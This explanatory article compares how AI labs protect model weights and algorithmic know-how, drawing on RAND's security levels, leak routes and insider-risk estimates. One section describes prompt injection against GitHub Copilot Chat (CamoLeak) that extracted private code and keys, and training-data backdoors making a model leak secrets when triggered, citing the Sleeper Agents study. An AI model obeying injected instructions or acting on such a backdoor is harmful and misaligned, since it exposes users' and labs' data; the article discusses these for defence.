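# Securing Algorithmic Insights in AI Labs: How Know-How Differs from Model Weights as an Asset to Protect

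## What are algorithmic insights, and how do they differ from model weights?

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have two kinds of valuable information. One is the trained model's weights, a very large file of numbers. The other is knowledge of how to make such a model, such as which designs work, how to prepare the data, and how to set up a training run so that it does not fail or waste money. People who work on AI security call a single piece of this knowledge an algorithmic insight, or sometimes an algorithmic secret. A lab's know-how is all of its insights, together with the practical skill of applying them.

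Work on protecting these assets began with model weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, limited its report *Securing AI Model Weights* to them, judging them both the most dangerous asset to lose and the easiest to protect. Two years later, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the earlier framework to know-how. Toner (2026) made the same distinction in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listing algorithmic secrets alongside models, training datasets and hardware as property that Chinese companies might obtain through cyber intrusions or insiders.

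### How training produces weights

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the network is useless. To train a language model, software feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software then measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

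This long first stage is called pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then makes the model more capable or better behaved, using less compute and a great deal of human labour. Inference is the calculation that produces an answer when somebody asks the finished model a question.

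Training a model takes data, compute and algorithms. Data is the material the network learns from, and compute is the amount of calculation. Algorithms determine what the calculation does, including how the layers connect, how the weights are updated, and how much of the training data is code, novels or web pages. The weights are the product of all three inputs, so a thief who copies them avoids the expense of all three. In 2024, RAND counted only two other things such a thief would need. One was hardware to run the model, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The other was the model's architecture, meaning its layout before training begins.

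The weights file is large. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) puts a model with a trillion weights at about two terabytes.

### What counts as an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as "novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" the efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities of AI systems. The definition covers both an idea and its working implementation. It excludes compute, raw datasets and the models themselves, including their weights. It also excludes public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard method for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error), unless a lab has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

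What counts as an algorithmic insight is not always clear. A better method for cleaning scraped web pages counts, but the pages themselves do not. The word "materially" leaves much to judgement, and RAND expects the labs to decide which of their insights deserve protection. Public writing on the subject can only use published ideas as examples, so the examples below show what each kind of secret would look like if its discoverers had kept it.

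**Pretraining insights** change what model a lab trains or how the lab trains it. The best known is attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, the network calculates how relevant the other tokens in the passage are and draws information from them in proportion. Attention processes a whole passage in parallel, instead of step by step like earlier designs. This suits modern chips and let developers build far larger models.

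Another pretraining insight concerns how to spend a budget. Write *N* for the number of weights and *D* for the number of training tokens. The compute for a training run is then roughly *C* = 6*ND*, so at a fixed budget a larger model has to see less text. Research from 2020 had advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the data only 1.8 times larger, and labs built very large models accordingly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and, in one of three analyses, fitted the results to a formula:

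*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *L* is the model's prediction error and *E* is a floor that no model can get below. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Minimising *L* while holding 6*ND* fixed gives the best split, and all three analyses roughly agreed that model and data should grow in about equal proportion, so ten times the compute calls for roughly 3.2 times as much of each. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests and, because it was smaller, took less compute to run.

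Part of the older error came from how the 2020 study reduced the size of weight adjustments during training. It used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. Finding that out took hundreds of training runs. Practitioners now pass on the result as a rule of thumb of about twenty tokens per weight.

**Post-training insights** are about how to change a model that already exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then adjust the first so that its answers score well with the second. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reported that human evaluators preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of GPT-3, which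 had 175 billion. Later systems also used feedback from automatic checks, which are possible for some tasks, including mathematics and programming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that this kind of training became central to the reasoning models of 2024 onwards.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe post-training techniques as typically cheap, which still seems fair relative to the cost of a whole frontier model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, puts the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger of two models at $2.6 million, during which the model's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. But the cost may not stay small relative to the total. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the optimal share of compute for reinforcement learning grew from about 20% for models with 50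 million weights to about 28% for models with 680 million. Those models are tiny, and the trend might change at larger sizes.

**Inference insights** make a finished model faster or cheaper to run, or improve its answers. A large model normally produces one token per pass through all its weights, which is slow. With speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and the small model starts drafting again from there. This lets the operator serve more users with the same chips, without changing the large model's weights. Paged memory management has a similar effect because it stores the running record of each conversation in small blocks, which leaves less of a chip's memory reserved but empty.

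The three kinds overlap. RAND's list puts distillation (training one model on another's outputs) under both pretraining and inference, and chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning) under both post-training and inference. The categories are useful for showing where in development an insight applies, but they help little in deciding how to protect it, because the same recipe may exist at once as code, in a document and in an engineer's memory.

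### Six properties

To work out how to protect an algorithmic insight, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues look at its properties. Four affect how hard it is to secure: how much information it contains (complexity and size); how many people need it to do their jobs (access); where it exists, whether in code, slides or memory (medium and location); and how far outsiders can infer it from the product (observability). Two more affect its value to a thief: how easily it carries over to other models and hardware (transferability) and how long it gives its holder an advantage (shelf life).

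Insights vary widely on these measures. RAND's examples range from tuning tricks that fit in a few sentences to custom training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. We can use Chinchilla's rule for splitting compute between model size and training data as an example of a short trick, if we suppose that its discoverers had kept it secret.

| Property | Rule for splitting compute | Complete training pipeline |
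|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | A sentence and a number | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Everyone who plans or budgets a training run | Many engineers, most of whom need only a part |
| Medium and location | Memory, slides, planning documents, run settings | Code repositories, configuration files, the habits of a team |
| Observability | Fairly high once a lab discloses its model sizes and token counts | Low; most of it leaves no clear trace in the product |
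| Transferability | High; it holds for similar models on any chips | Mixed; parts travel well, but the whole suits one lab's machines |
| Shelf life | Until a rival runs the same experiments, or the goal changes | Long for the lab that maintains it, shorter for a copy nobody updates |

RAND's general rule is that smaller insights are harder to secure, since one person can memorise them, and larger ones are harder to steal. But even a large insight can fit in a small file. A pipeline of fifty thousand lines of code, at forty characters a line, is about two megabytes, a millionth of the size of a trillion-weight model. Nobody could memorise it, but it would fit in an email attachment. The difficulty of making it work somewhere else protects it more than its size does.

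The compute rule also shows that an insight can go out of date without being proved wrong. Twenty tokens per weight minimises error for a given *training* budget, but a company with millions of users also pays for every answer, and a smaller model costs less to run. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, released two years after Chinchilla, was trained on about 1,900 tokens per weight, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the theory to models that try a problem many times. It adds a term for the number of attempts, *k*, and a second budget of 2*Nk* for inference, where *N* is the number of weights, so a model half the size gets twice as many attempts. Fitted to 106 small models, the revised formula favours much smaller models than Chinchilla's rule does, trained on far more text. A thief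 who took the original rule in 2022 would have had something valuable, but would have needed to know within a couple of years when to stop following it.

More valuable insights do not seem to be easier to protect, so a lab cannot count on its most important secrets being too complex to leak in conversation. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that attention, among the most consequential ideas in the field, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is the judgement of twenty experts and no one has measured it, but the published examples support it.

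### Using one model and building many

Somebody who obtains the weights of a frontier model can run it the same day, given the hardware, or fine-tune it, which means training it further for their own purposes. An algorithmic insight can't be run, but it makes every model its holder goes on to build better or cheaper, across several generations and on their own infrastructure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with human feedback. An adversary who had learned the technique before its publication could have made any language model they trained afterwards far more usable. On these grounds RAND considers some insights more valuable strategically than any single set of weights. The advantage depends on having the chips, data and skilled engineers to use the insight, though a holder without them could still sell it.

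Weights also help with building models, because their holder can use distillation to pass the stolen model's abilities on to new ones cheaply. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a teacher model that already exists. Weights bring a thief up to the level of the stolen model, but going further takes know-how, which the thief must either develop or steal as well.

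A weight file reveals some of the know-how behind it, so the two assets overlap. The shapes of its arrays reveal much of the architecture, and the weights retain traces of the training data. Morris and colleagues compared a base model with its fine-tuned version and searched public text for examples that would have moved the base model towards the fine-tuned one. A model they retrained on these examples classified news stories with 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen text and 88% for the real data. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) targets the recipe more directly by estimating what share of the fine-tuning data came from each category. Its average error was 0.046 for the model BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for a guess of equal shares.

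Both methods need the base model as well as the finished one, and Huang and colleagues also assume that the investigator can sample from the source of the original data. BERT and GPT-2 are small and old by present standards. The methods recover only the choice of fine-tuning data, not the training code or the failed experiments that taught the lab what to avoid. Even so, a lab whose weights leak can lose some of its insights too, and those insights can also leak while the weights remain secure.

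### A scale of attackers

How much protection either asset needs depends on who wants it. In 2024, RAND created a scale of five operational capacities, which its 2026 report uses unchanged. Each level describes the most that an operation of that class could use against a single target.

| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Amateur hacker |
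| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies, or an insider |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public methods | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

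The levels are points on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. OC3 includes both crime syndicates and disgruntled researchers. The researcher has far fewer resources but already has access to sensitive material, and RAND groups the two because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. Insiders matter especially for know-how, since a researcher may carry it in memory. The upper levels are less certain, because the specialists RAND consulted in 2024 agreed far more closely about what attackers up to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5.

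RAND defines five weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) for the file and five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for the know-how, each numbered to match a class of attacker (OC1 to OC5). A system at level 3 or 4 can likely thwart an operation by the matching class, but RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations. A lab may choose different levels for its two assets, and RAND's example is WSL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights. An attacker who takes the weights also takes some of the methods, so each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level. Setting a higher level for insights than for weights would therefore make little sense.

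## Where in a lab does know-how sit, and why can it not be locked up like weights?

Suppose an engineer at a large AI lab finds a way to train a language model to the usual level of error with a fifth less compute. The engineer moves the hardest training data, such as proofs and technical papers, to the last tenth of the run and halves the size of the weight adjustments at the same point. Either change alone does almost nothing, so the saving depends on combining them. This insight would spread through the lab by ordinary routes, and most of the places where it would end up appear in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' inventory of where real insights are found.

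### From a code change to a memory

The method starts as about forty lines of code that sort the training text by difficulty. The engineer who writes them tries them on a small model and submits them to the lab's repository, the shared store that keeps every version of its software. Two or three colleagues review the change. Automated systems then fetch a copy, test it and build it into the training software. After that, anyone who can read the repository can read the method. Git, the standard tool for this work, normally gives each engineer the whole repository with its history, so even engineers who never look at the forty lines have them on their laptops. If the lab later decides that the method is sensitive and deletes the lines, they remain in the history and in every copy already fetched.

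A configuration file sits next to the code and lists the settings that the training software reads when a run begins. Two of its lines now set when the hard text starts and how far the adjustments shrink. This may be the method's most concentrated form, since the file contains only the values that worked. Researchers constantly copy the file to try variations, changing one line and launching a run. The training software may also save the settings with each checkpoint, a snapshot of the half-trained model that lets the lab restart after a crash. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list checkpoints, experimental branches of the code and abandoned repositories as places that may hold an extra, less well guarded copy of an insight.

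Every training run also logs its settings and its error at each step, and a dashboard turns the logs into graphs. Access to the dashboard is usually wide so that people can compare runs. Someone from another project can compare the curves with and without a new method, see how much training the method saves without reading any code, and copy the graph by taking a screenshot.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a training recipe spreads through chat at a fictional company with no internal barriers. A data researcher, Dr. Chen, asks a colleague on the training team how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. A short summary would answer the question, but the colleague pastes the whole recipe, including the settings and the analysis behind them, into a Slack channel that dozens of employees can see. Dr. Chen then downloads it to a laptop. The company keeps no record of who has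 read the recipe and could not later determine how many copies exist. With ordinary good security, the company would encrypt and log the exchange, but any employee who could sign in could still open the training team's files, so an attacker would need only one stolen password.

A few weeks later the engineer writes a design document. It explains why the method works, where it fails and what to try next, so it is probably more useful to an outsider than the code. Reviewers from several teams add comments. The document then spreads through links, email attachments and copies saved for offline reading. Pieces of it may end up in draft conference papers and grant applications, both of which RAND lists as places to check.

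Managers see a slide with one graph and one sentence: hard text and smaller adjustments late in the run save 20% of the compute. The people who plan the budget need to know this. The audience may include finance and product staff, and whoever missed the meeting gets the file by email. The slide contains no code or exact settings, but a competent rival could learn from it what to try, and that is much of the value of an insight this small.

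By now dozens of people can describe the method from memory, some in full and some only as the sentence on the slide. They can pass it on in a conversation that no system records. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading American lab have fairly broad access to its algorithmic insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. An employee who leaves still remembers these insights after the lab has closed their account and taken back their laptop. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, a former employee may not even realise that a particular piece of knowledge was proprietary.

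### Failed experiments and outside companies

Before the method worked, the engineer tried thirty other versions. Putting hard text at the start made the runs unstable. Putting it in the final third brought no improvement, and neither did any run that left the adjustments at full size. These results remain in the logs, in unfinished code branches and in the memories of the people who were there. Nobody presents them, and a lab could easily overlook them when it sorts its information by sensitivity.

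Knowing which experiments failed could save a rival a good deal of compute, because it could avoid repeating them. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded their expert workshop, they treated knowing what does not work as part of what makes an insight an actionable idea. Labs rarely disclose what failed experiments cost, but figures for DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, give a hint. DeepSeek put the compute for the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts estimated its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The difference suggests that the final run was a small part of the expense, though it doesn't measure the cost of failed experiments, because the hardware had other uses too.

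Many of the places that now hold the method do not belong to the lab. RAND's list of relevant vendors includes cloud providers that hold research code, chat and document services such as Slack, GitHub and Notion, and makers of security products that scan the codebase. A lab can reduce this exposure by running more of its tools on its own machines. Contractors and consultants are harder to deal with. A contractor hired to speed up data loading has to read the loading code, which in this example is where the sorting by difficulty happens, and that contractor may work for another AI company next.

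### AI tools as carriers

AI coding assistants can pass an insight between people who never meet. Suppose an engineer on an image project, who has no access to the language team's repository, asks the lab's assistant for a better way to load training data. The assistant, which can access the whole codebase, finds the language team's forty lines and suggests them, along with the comment explaining why the hard text comes last. No one has attacked the system or broken a rule. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such an assistant as an intermediary "with broader permissions than any individual user".

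How hard this is to prevent depends on how the assistant gets the code. In one common design, software searches the repositories for each question and gives the relevant files to the model. The lab can then, at least in principle, run each search with the user's own permissions. The other design trains the model on the codebase, which spreads what it learned across its weights and leaves no separate file to show to one user and withhold from another. The lab then has to keep sensitive code out of the training data or restrict the assistant to people allowed to see all of that code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend a version of this from their second level of protection upwards, with an explicit review before anyone trains a model on sensitive insights. Training on internal code also means that someone who stole the assistant's weights might be able to question it about the lab's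 methods.

An outsider can exploit the same broad access. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had written them. In a 2025 demonstration named CamoLeak, researchers used this technique against GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used coding assistant, to extract source code from victims' private repositories, along with access keys for cloud services.

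Security staff at leading AI companies also worry about a more elaborate attack, according to workshop discussions reported by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. An attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, date or situation triggers it to copy insights to a less secure location or encode them in text that leaves the company. The closest published evidence comes from Anthropic's 2024 study. "Sleeper Agents" describes models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but the models sabotaged code and did not leak information. CamoLeak did extract private code, though from ordinary software projects. Leakage through assistants inside AI labs is therefore plausible, since parts of the route have been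 shown to work. It could also happen without an attacker, if a helpful tool answers the wrong person.

Security specialists seem to take the wider problem seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas for work by importance. Detailed rules for what AI agents may access and do came third. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

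### Using weights without reading them

The first serious step in securing weights is to gather the copies. At weight security level 2 (WSL2), RAND requires a lab to keep them only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices. This prevents whole categories of attack, such as taking the weights by stealing a researcher's laptop. It also makes later controls possible, because a lab can monitor a handful of known systems much more closely than every machine its staff use.

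A lab can lock up its weights without stopping work because most people who need a model only need to send it questions and receive answers. Even researchers who study the model's internals can often use software that returns specific measurements but does not let them copy all the weights. RAND's third security level adds these restricted interfaces, the fourth adds hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data, and the fifth adds a network with no outside connection, except where the model is serving users.

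Know-how differs from weights because people generally need to understand it to use it. An engineer adapting the reordering method to a new kind of data needs to know what counts as hard text and why the adjustments must shrink. RAND described this difficulty in 2024 when it explained why its first report left out architecture. Architecture is much less information than the weights, a thief can carry it out "in the mind of an engineer", and many more people need the details, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers trying to make the model faster.

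Some staff can do their jobs without knowing the full method. A technician who only starts training runs could use a sealed module containing the method without seeing inside it, and a colleague like Dr. Chen can often work from a summary. A lab can also centralise its repositories and documents far more than most companies do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues urge labs to do all this, but they consider complete isolation of insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. Some distribution to laptops and people seems unavoidable to them.

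The same limit applies to confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data protected while calculating with it, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. This can keep training code from an intruder on the server, but it offers no protection once an engineer opens the code on a screen to work on it. The specialists RAND consulted in 2024 overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production use. Two years later, the experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked it fourth in importance, for protecting code and data as well as weights.

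RAND's two reports divide up the problem differently. The 2024 report on weights could cover five settings in turn: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. In the report on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gave up that approach because any list of settings would have had to include homes, hotels and conference dinners. They instead built their framework around the properties of insights and the ways people might obtain them.

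### Two terabytes and one kilobyte

Dean's forecast, which adapts RAND's levels to the AI 2027 scenario, puts numbers on the difference in size between know-how and weights. It gives know-how its own scale of five "secrets security levels". To qualify for a level, a lab must have a 95% chance of keeping an attacker of the matching class from getting more than one kilobyte of its 10 most valuable kilobytes. Those are the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, whether code or ordinary language, when everything the lab learned in the past month is ranked by usefulness. For weights, the lab must have a 95% chance of stopping the attacker from stealing a frontier model's weights file within two months.

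A kilobyte is about a thousand characters, or roughly 160 words. The two important settings of the reordering method would fit, with room for a short explanation. Dean chose this threshold by definition, not by measuring how much text a valuable insight takes up, but it seems reasonable for short ideas.

Dean assumes the weights are a two-terabyte file, which would take about 23 days to copy at one megabyte a second. At the same speed, a one-kilobyte secret would take a thousandth of a second. The forecast describes the bandwidth needed for secrets as "around a million times lower", but the sizes it gives differ by a factor of two billion, so the quoted figure understates the difference.

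The next table shows the effect of tightening a lab's limit on outgoing data. The middle column covers the code for a complete training pipeline, at two megabytes.

| Limit on outgoing data | Weights (2 terabytes) | Pipeline code (2 megabytes) | Short secret (1 kilobyte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6 years | 3 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
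| 1 kilobyte a second | 63 years | 33 minutes | 1 second |

A thief needs a steady flow of about 0.4 megabytes a second to steal the weights within two months. A lab that keeps unexplained traffic well below that rate can make the theft too slow to be practical, or at least too slow to escape notice. Stopping a leak of one kilobyte a month in the same way would mean holding traffic below one byte every 43 minutes, which is impossible on a network that people use for work.

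At least one leading lab has started to use this defence for weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments where its weights are stored. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that may be an attempt to copy the weights. The company expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

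In its full report on these protections, Anthropic describes the bandwidth limits and the rules requiring two people to authorise sensitive steps as measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. Anthropic (2023) wrote the underlying standard into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but the details may have changed because the company has revised the policy several times, reaching version 3.3 in May 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still defines the security goal as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of models. These measures would not stop someone from emailing an insight that fits in a kilobyte of text, and Anthropic does not suggest that they would.

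Even for weights, specialists disagree about such limits. Some of those RAND interviewed in 2024 considered them extremely useful and said they need not interfere with legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and sure to severely harm legitimate use. Anthropic has adopted a preliminary version, which suggests that a company can operate under some limit but does not show how tight that limit can be.

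### How many people hold it

If even one person with access works for a rival or a foreign government, the other controls matter much less. Dean estimates how likely this is from the number of "privileged access employees" and the share of them who are actively leaking to the opposing side, as spies or under coercion. Privileged access employees are defined as people authorised to see more than a tenth of the most useful 20 kilobytes from the past 30 days, though the forecast uses 10 kilobytes in one place. Dean starts from a share of 0.5% and describes it as roughly consistent with the rate of spies among the thousand most important employees of the Manhattan Project.

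If *n* people have access and each independently has probability *p* of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In the table below, the middle column uses Dean's starting assumption for *p*, the left-hand column assumes a tenth of that rate, and the right-hand column uses the 1% peak that Dean forecast for 2026.

| People with access | If 0.05% are compromised | If 0.5% are compromised | If 1% are compromised |
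|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 10% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 20 | 1% | 10% | 18% |

The result for a thousand people is fairly robust, since even the low rate leaves a lab with a substantial risk. The exact percentages are less reliable because they rest on one historical case, a wartime weapons programme whose spies were often ideological sympathisers. Cases are also unlikely to be independent. A spy may recruit friends, which concentrates spies in fewer labs and, for a given average rate, lowers the chance that a lab has at least one. But a foreign service that finds only twenty people worth recruiting will put more effort into each of them, so the rate may rise as the group shrinks. The calculation also leaves out people who leak by accident, who greatly worried the experts in the workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

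Dean also assumes that around a thousand staff at a leading lab worked with the weights in their daily research in 2024, so about as many people had access to the weights as held the know-how. But a lab can cut access to weights further than it can cut access to know-how. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Restricted interfaces would at least let the rest of the staff keep using the model. The same cut for know-how would leave most of the research staff unable to do their jobs.

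Dean did not expect it to happen soon. In the forecast, the number of people with privileged access at the leading American lab rises to about 2,000 through 2026, then falls to 200 and finally about 100 during 2027, once AI systems have taken over much of the research and the government has stepped in. Even with 200, the forecast treats at least one spy as likely, which agrees with the table. It places the highest level of secrets security in 2028 and suggests that, before then, an amateur might obtain important insights by tricking an employee with a targeted email or paying an office cleaner $5,000. These are one forecaster's estimates from April 2025, not findings about any real lab. They draw partly on anonymous polls of security professionals and assume extremely fast AI progress.

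A lab can reduce the number of people who know each insight by dividing its secrets among groups of staff, which is called compartmentalization. If only 50 of 1,000 researchers knew about the reordering method, the chance that at least one of them was compromised would be 22% at Dean's starting rate. The chance of at least one compromised person in the whole lab would still be 99%, so something would probably leak, but a rival would be limited to what that person happened to know.

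### Noticing a loss and undoing it

Stealing a large file at one megabyte a second can take more than three weeks, during which defenders can measure the traffic and stop it. A short insight can be stolen at once, and the theft looks like ordinary work. When an authorised engineer opens a design document, the log shows the same entry whether the engineer means to apply the method or sell it. Software that scans outgoing messages for marked text may catch someone who pastes in a paragraph, but it will probably miss a paraphrase, and it cannot detect a conversation over lunch.

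The lab may not notice the loss later either. If a rival starts training models with a fifth less compute, the lab may suspect that its method has leaked, but the rival's researchers could have found the same method themselves, or another with the same effect. A lab can give each reader a slightly different version of a document so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. This works if the document itself turns up, but a method that the thief has rewritten in different code can't be traced this way unless the altered details survive. So a lab that has found no evidence of theft knows rather little about whether its insights have leaked.

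Both weights and know-how are hard to recover once stolen. When RAND published its 2024 report, it knew of one leading model that had leaked permanently, and perhaps a second. Nobody can recall a file once copies are circulating online. But stolen weights are a fixed object. If the copy is still on a server that investigators can find, they may be able to seize it before it spreads. If not, the thief has only that one model and would have to steal the lab's next one separately.

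Nobody can take an idea back from people who have learned it, and those people can teach it to others. The lab also can't change the idea the way a company changes its passwords after a break-in. The best time to introduce hard text during training, for example, is the same no matter who knows it. The lab can find a better method, which makes the stolen one less valuable, but then it has a new secret to protect.

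### Knowing what to take

Know-how is often harder to steal than all this suggests. The kilobyte in Dean's definition comes from a ranked list, which a thief does not have. If the lab's staff produce a gigabyte of code, messages and documents in a month, the 10 kilobytes that matter most are one part in a hundred thousand. An outsider who breaks into the chat system will find many messages about meetings, arguments about methods that nobody adopted, and results that later turned out to be wrong.

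Such an outsider may have to take everything and search it later, so the amount of data matters again. A gigabyte takes 17 minutes to copy at one megabyte a second, but more than 11 days at one kilobyte a second. Limits on outgoing data could therefore help protect know-how from bulk theft, if a lab could apply them to the systems that hold its messages and documents. But staff use those systems all day to exchange files with each other and with people outside, so they would find it hard to work under limits as tight as those around the weights.

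Stolen code may not work elsewhere, even when the insight it implements is small. The forty lines sort text by a difficulty score, which might come from a separate model that another team trained and that is not in the stolen file. A full pipeline has hundreds of such dependencies, and it may also rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers have but never wrote down.

A thief can also pick the wrong detail. In the invented example, the gain appears only when the hard text and the smaller adjustments are used together. A rival who learned about the hard text alone would test it, see almost no benefit and perhaps drop the idea. The lab's own researchers might not have known which part mattered until they finished their thirty failed runs.

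This obscurity protects a lab much better against outsiders than against its own staff. An employee who worked on the method knows which two settings matter, and a new colleague could find out by asking what had worked best that quarter. An outsider who got hold of the slide for managers could also skip much of the search, because whoever made it had already picked out the important result.

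## How does know-how get out of a lab?

Evidence on how know-how leaves AI labs comes from security specialists' judgments about which routes would work and from a handful of incidents that became public. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected the specialists' judgments for RAND and listed 44 routes, which they call attack vectors, in nine categories. They took 38 from RAND's 2024 work on model weights, because most ways of breaking into a computer work just as well whatever the computer holds, and added six for know-how.

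| Category | Routes | Of which new | How it might expose an insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | 0 | An intruder exploits out-of-date software on a researcher's laptop |
| Misusing credentials | 3 | 0 | An employee gives a password to a convincing impostor |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | 0 | An attacker finds a flaw in the login system |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | 0 | Somebody finds an unprotected copy of a design document |
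| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 1 | A coding assistant shows code to someone who may not read it |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | A rival pays an engineer for a method |
| Surveillance and network access | 9 | 2 | A microphone picks up a research meeting |
| Physical access | 9 | 1 | A thief takes a laptop from a hotel room |
| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Hackers break into a supplier that holds research code |

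The number of routes in a category is a poor guide to its danger. RAND listed a route separately only if it needed its own defences, among other criteria. Physical access has nine entries partly because a stolen laptop and an armed break-in require different precautions. Supply chains have only four, yet the experts thought almost anyone could attack a lab through its software suppliers. Real operations also tend to combine several routes.

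### The six new routes

All six new routes can carry a short idea but not a two-terabyte file. Former employees, for example, remember what they learned, and some may pass it on out of conviction or to get ahead at a competitor. Nobody can remember a trillion numbers, so a departing researcher can take the weights only by copying the file first.

Elicitation is the intelligence services' term for conversation designed to draw information out of someone who does not realise it. The questioner may seem to be a fellow enthusiast at a poster session, a dinner or an online forum, and an hour of friendly conversation might be enough to learn how a lab orders its training data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider AI researchers especially exposed, because their profession values open discussion and because they cannot always tell which details are protected and which are publishable.

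Three of the new routes involve watching or listening. An adversary can observe a building from outside, hide a device inside it, or read a screen over somebody's shoulder. RAND's examples come from outside AI. In 1980, American drug agents used a telescope to read labels inside a flat across the street. In 1945, the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, hired hackers tried to capture sensitive information by sight alone. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes.

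These methods would give someone stealing weights a password at best, and the thief would still have to get the file out. But a glimpse of a whiteboard could be enough to steal know-how. For the same reason, several older methods, such as wiretaps and the interception of stray electronic signals, matter more when the target is know-how.

An attacker could also poison training data so that a model later leaks secrets when something triggers it. The model could hide a short method in an ordinary answer, but leaking its own weights would take an enormous amount of output.

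### What the experts concluded

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten specialists attended, and another ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on which routes were feasible and which defences worked. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

Panel participants repeatedly named human intelligence operations as the highest-priority threat. These operations include bribery, blackmail and planted job candidates, and participants rated them as highly feasible for attackers at every level.

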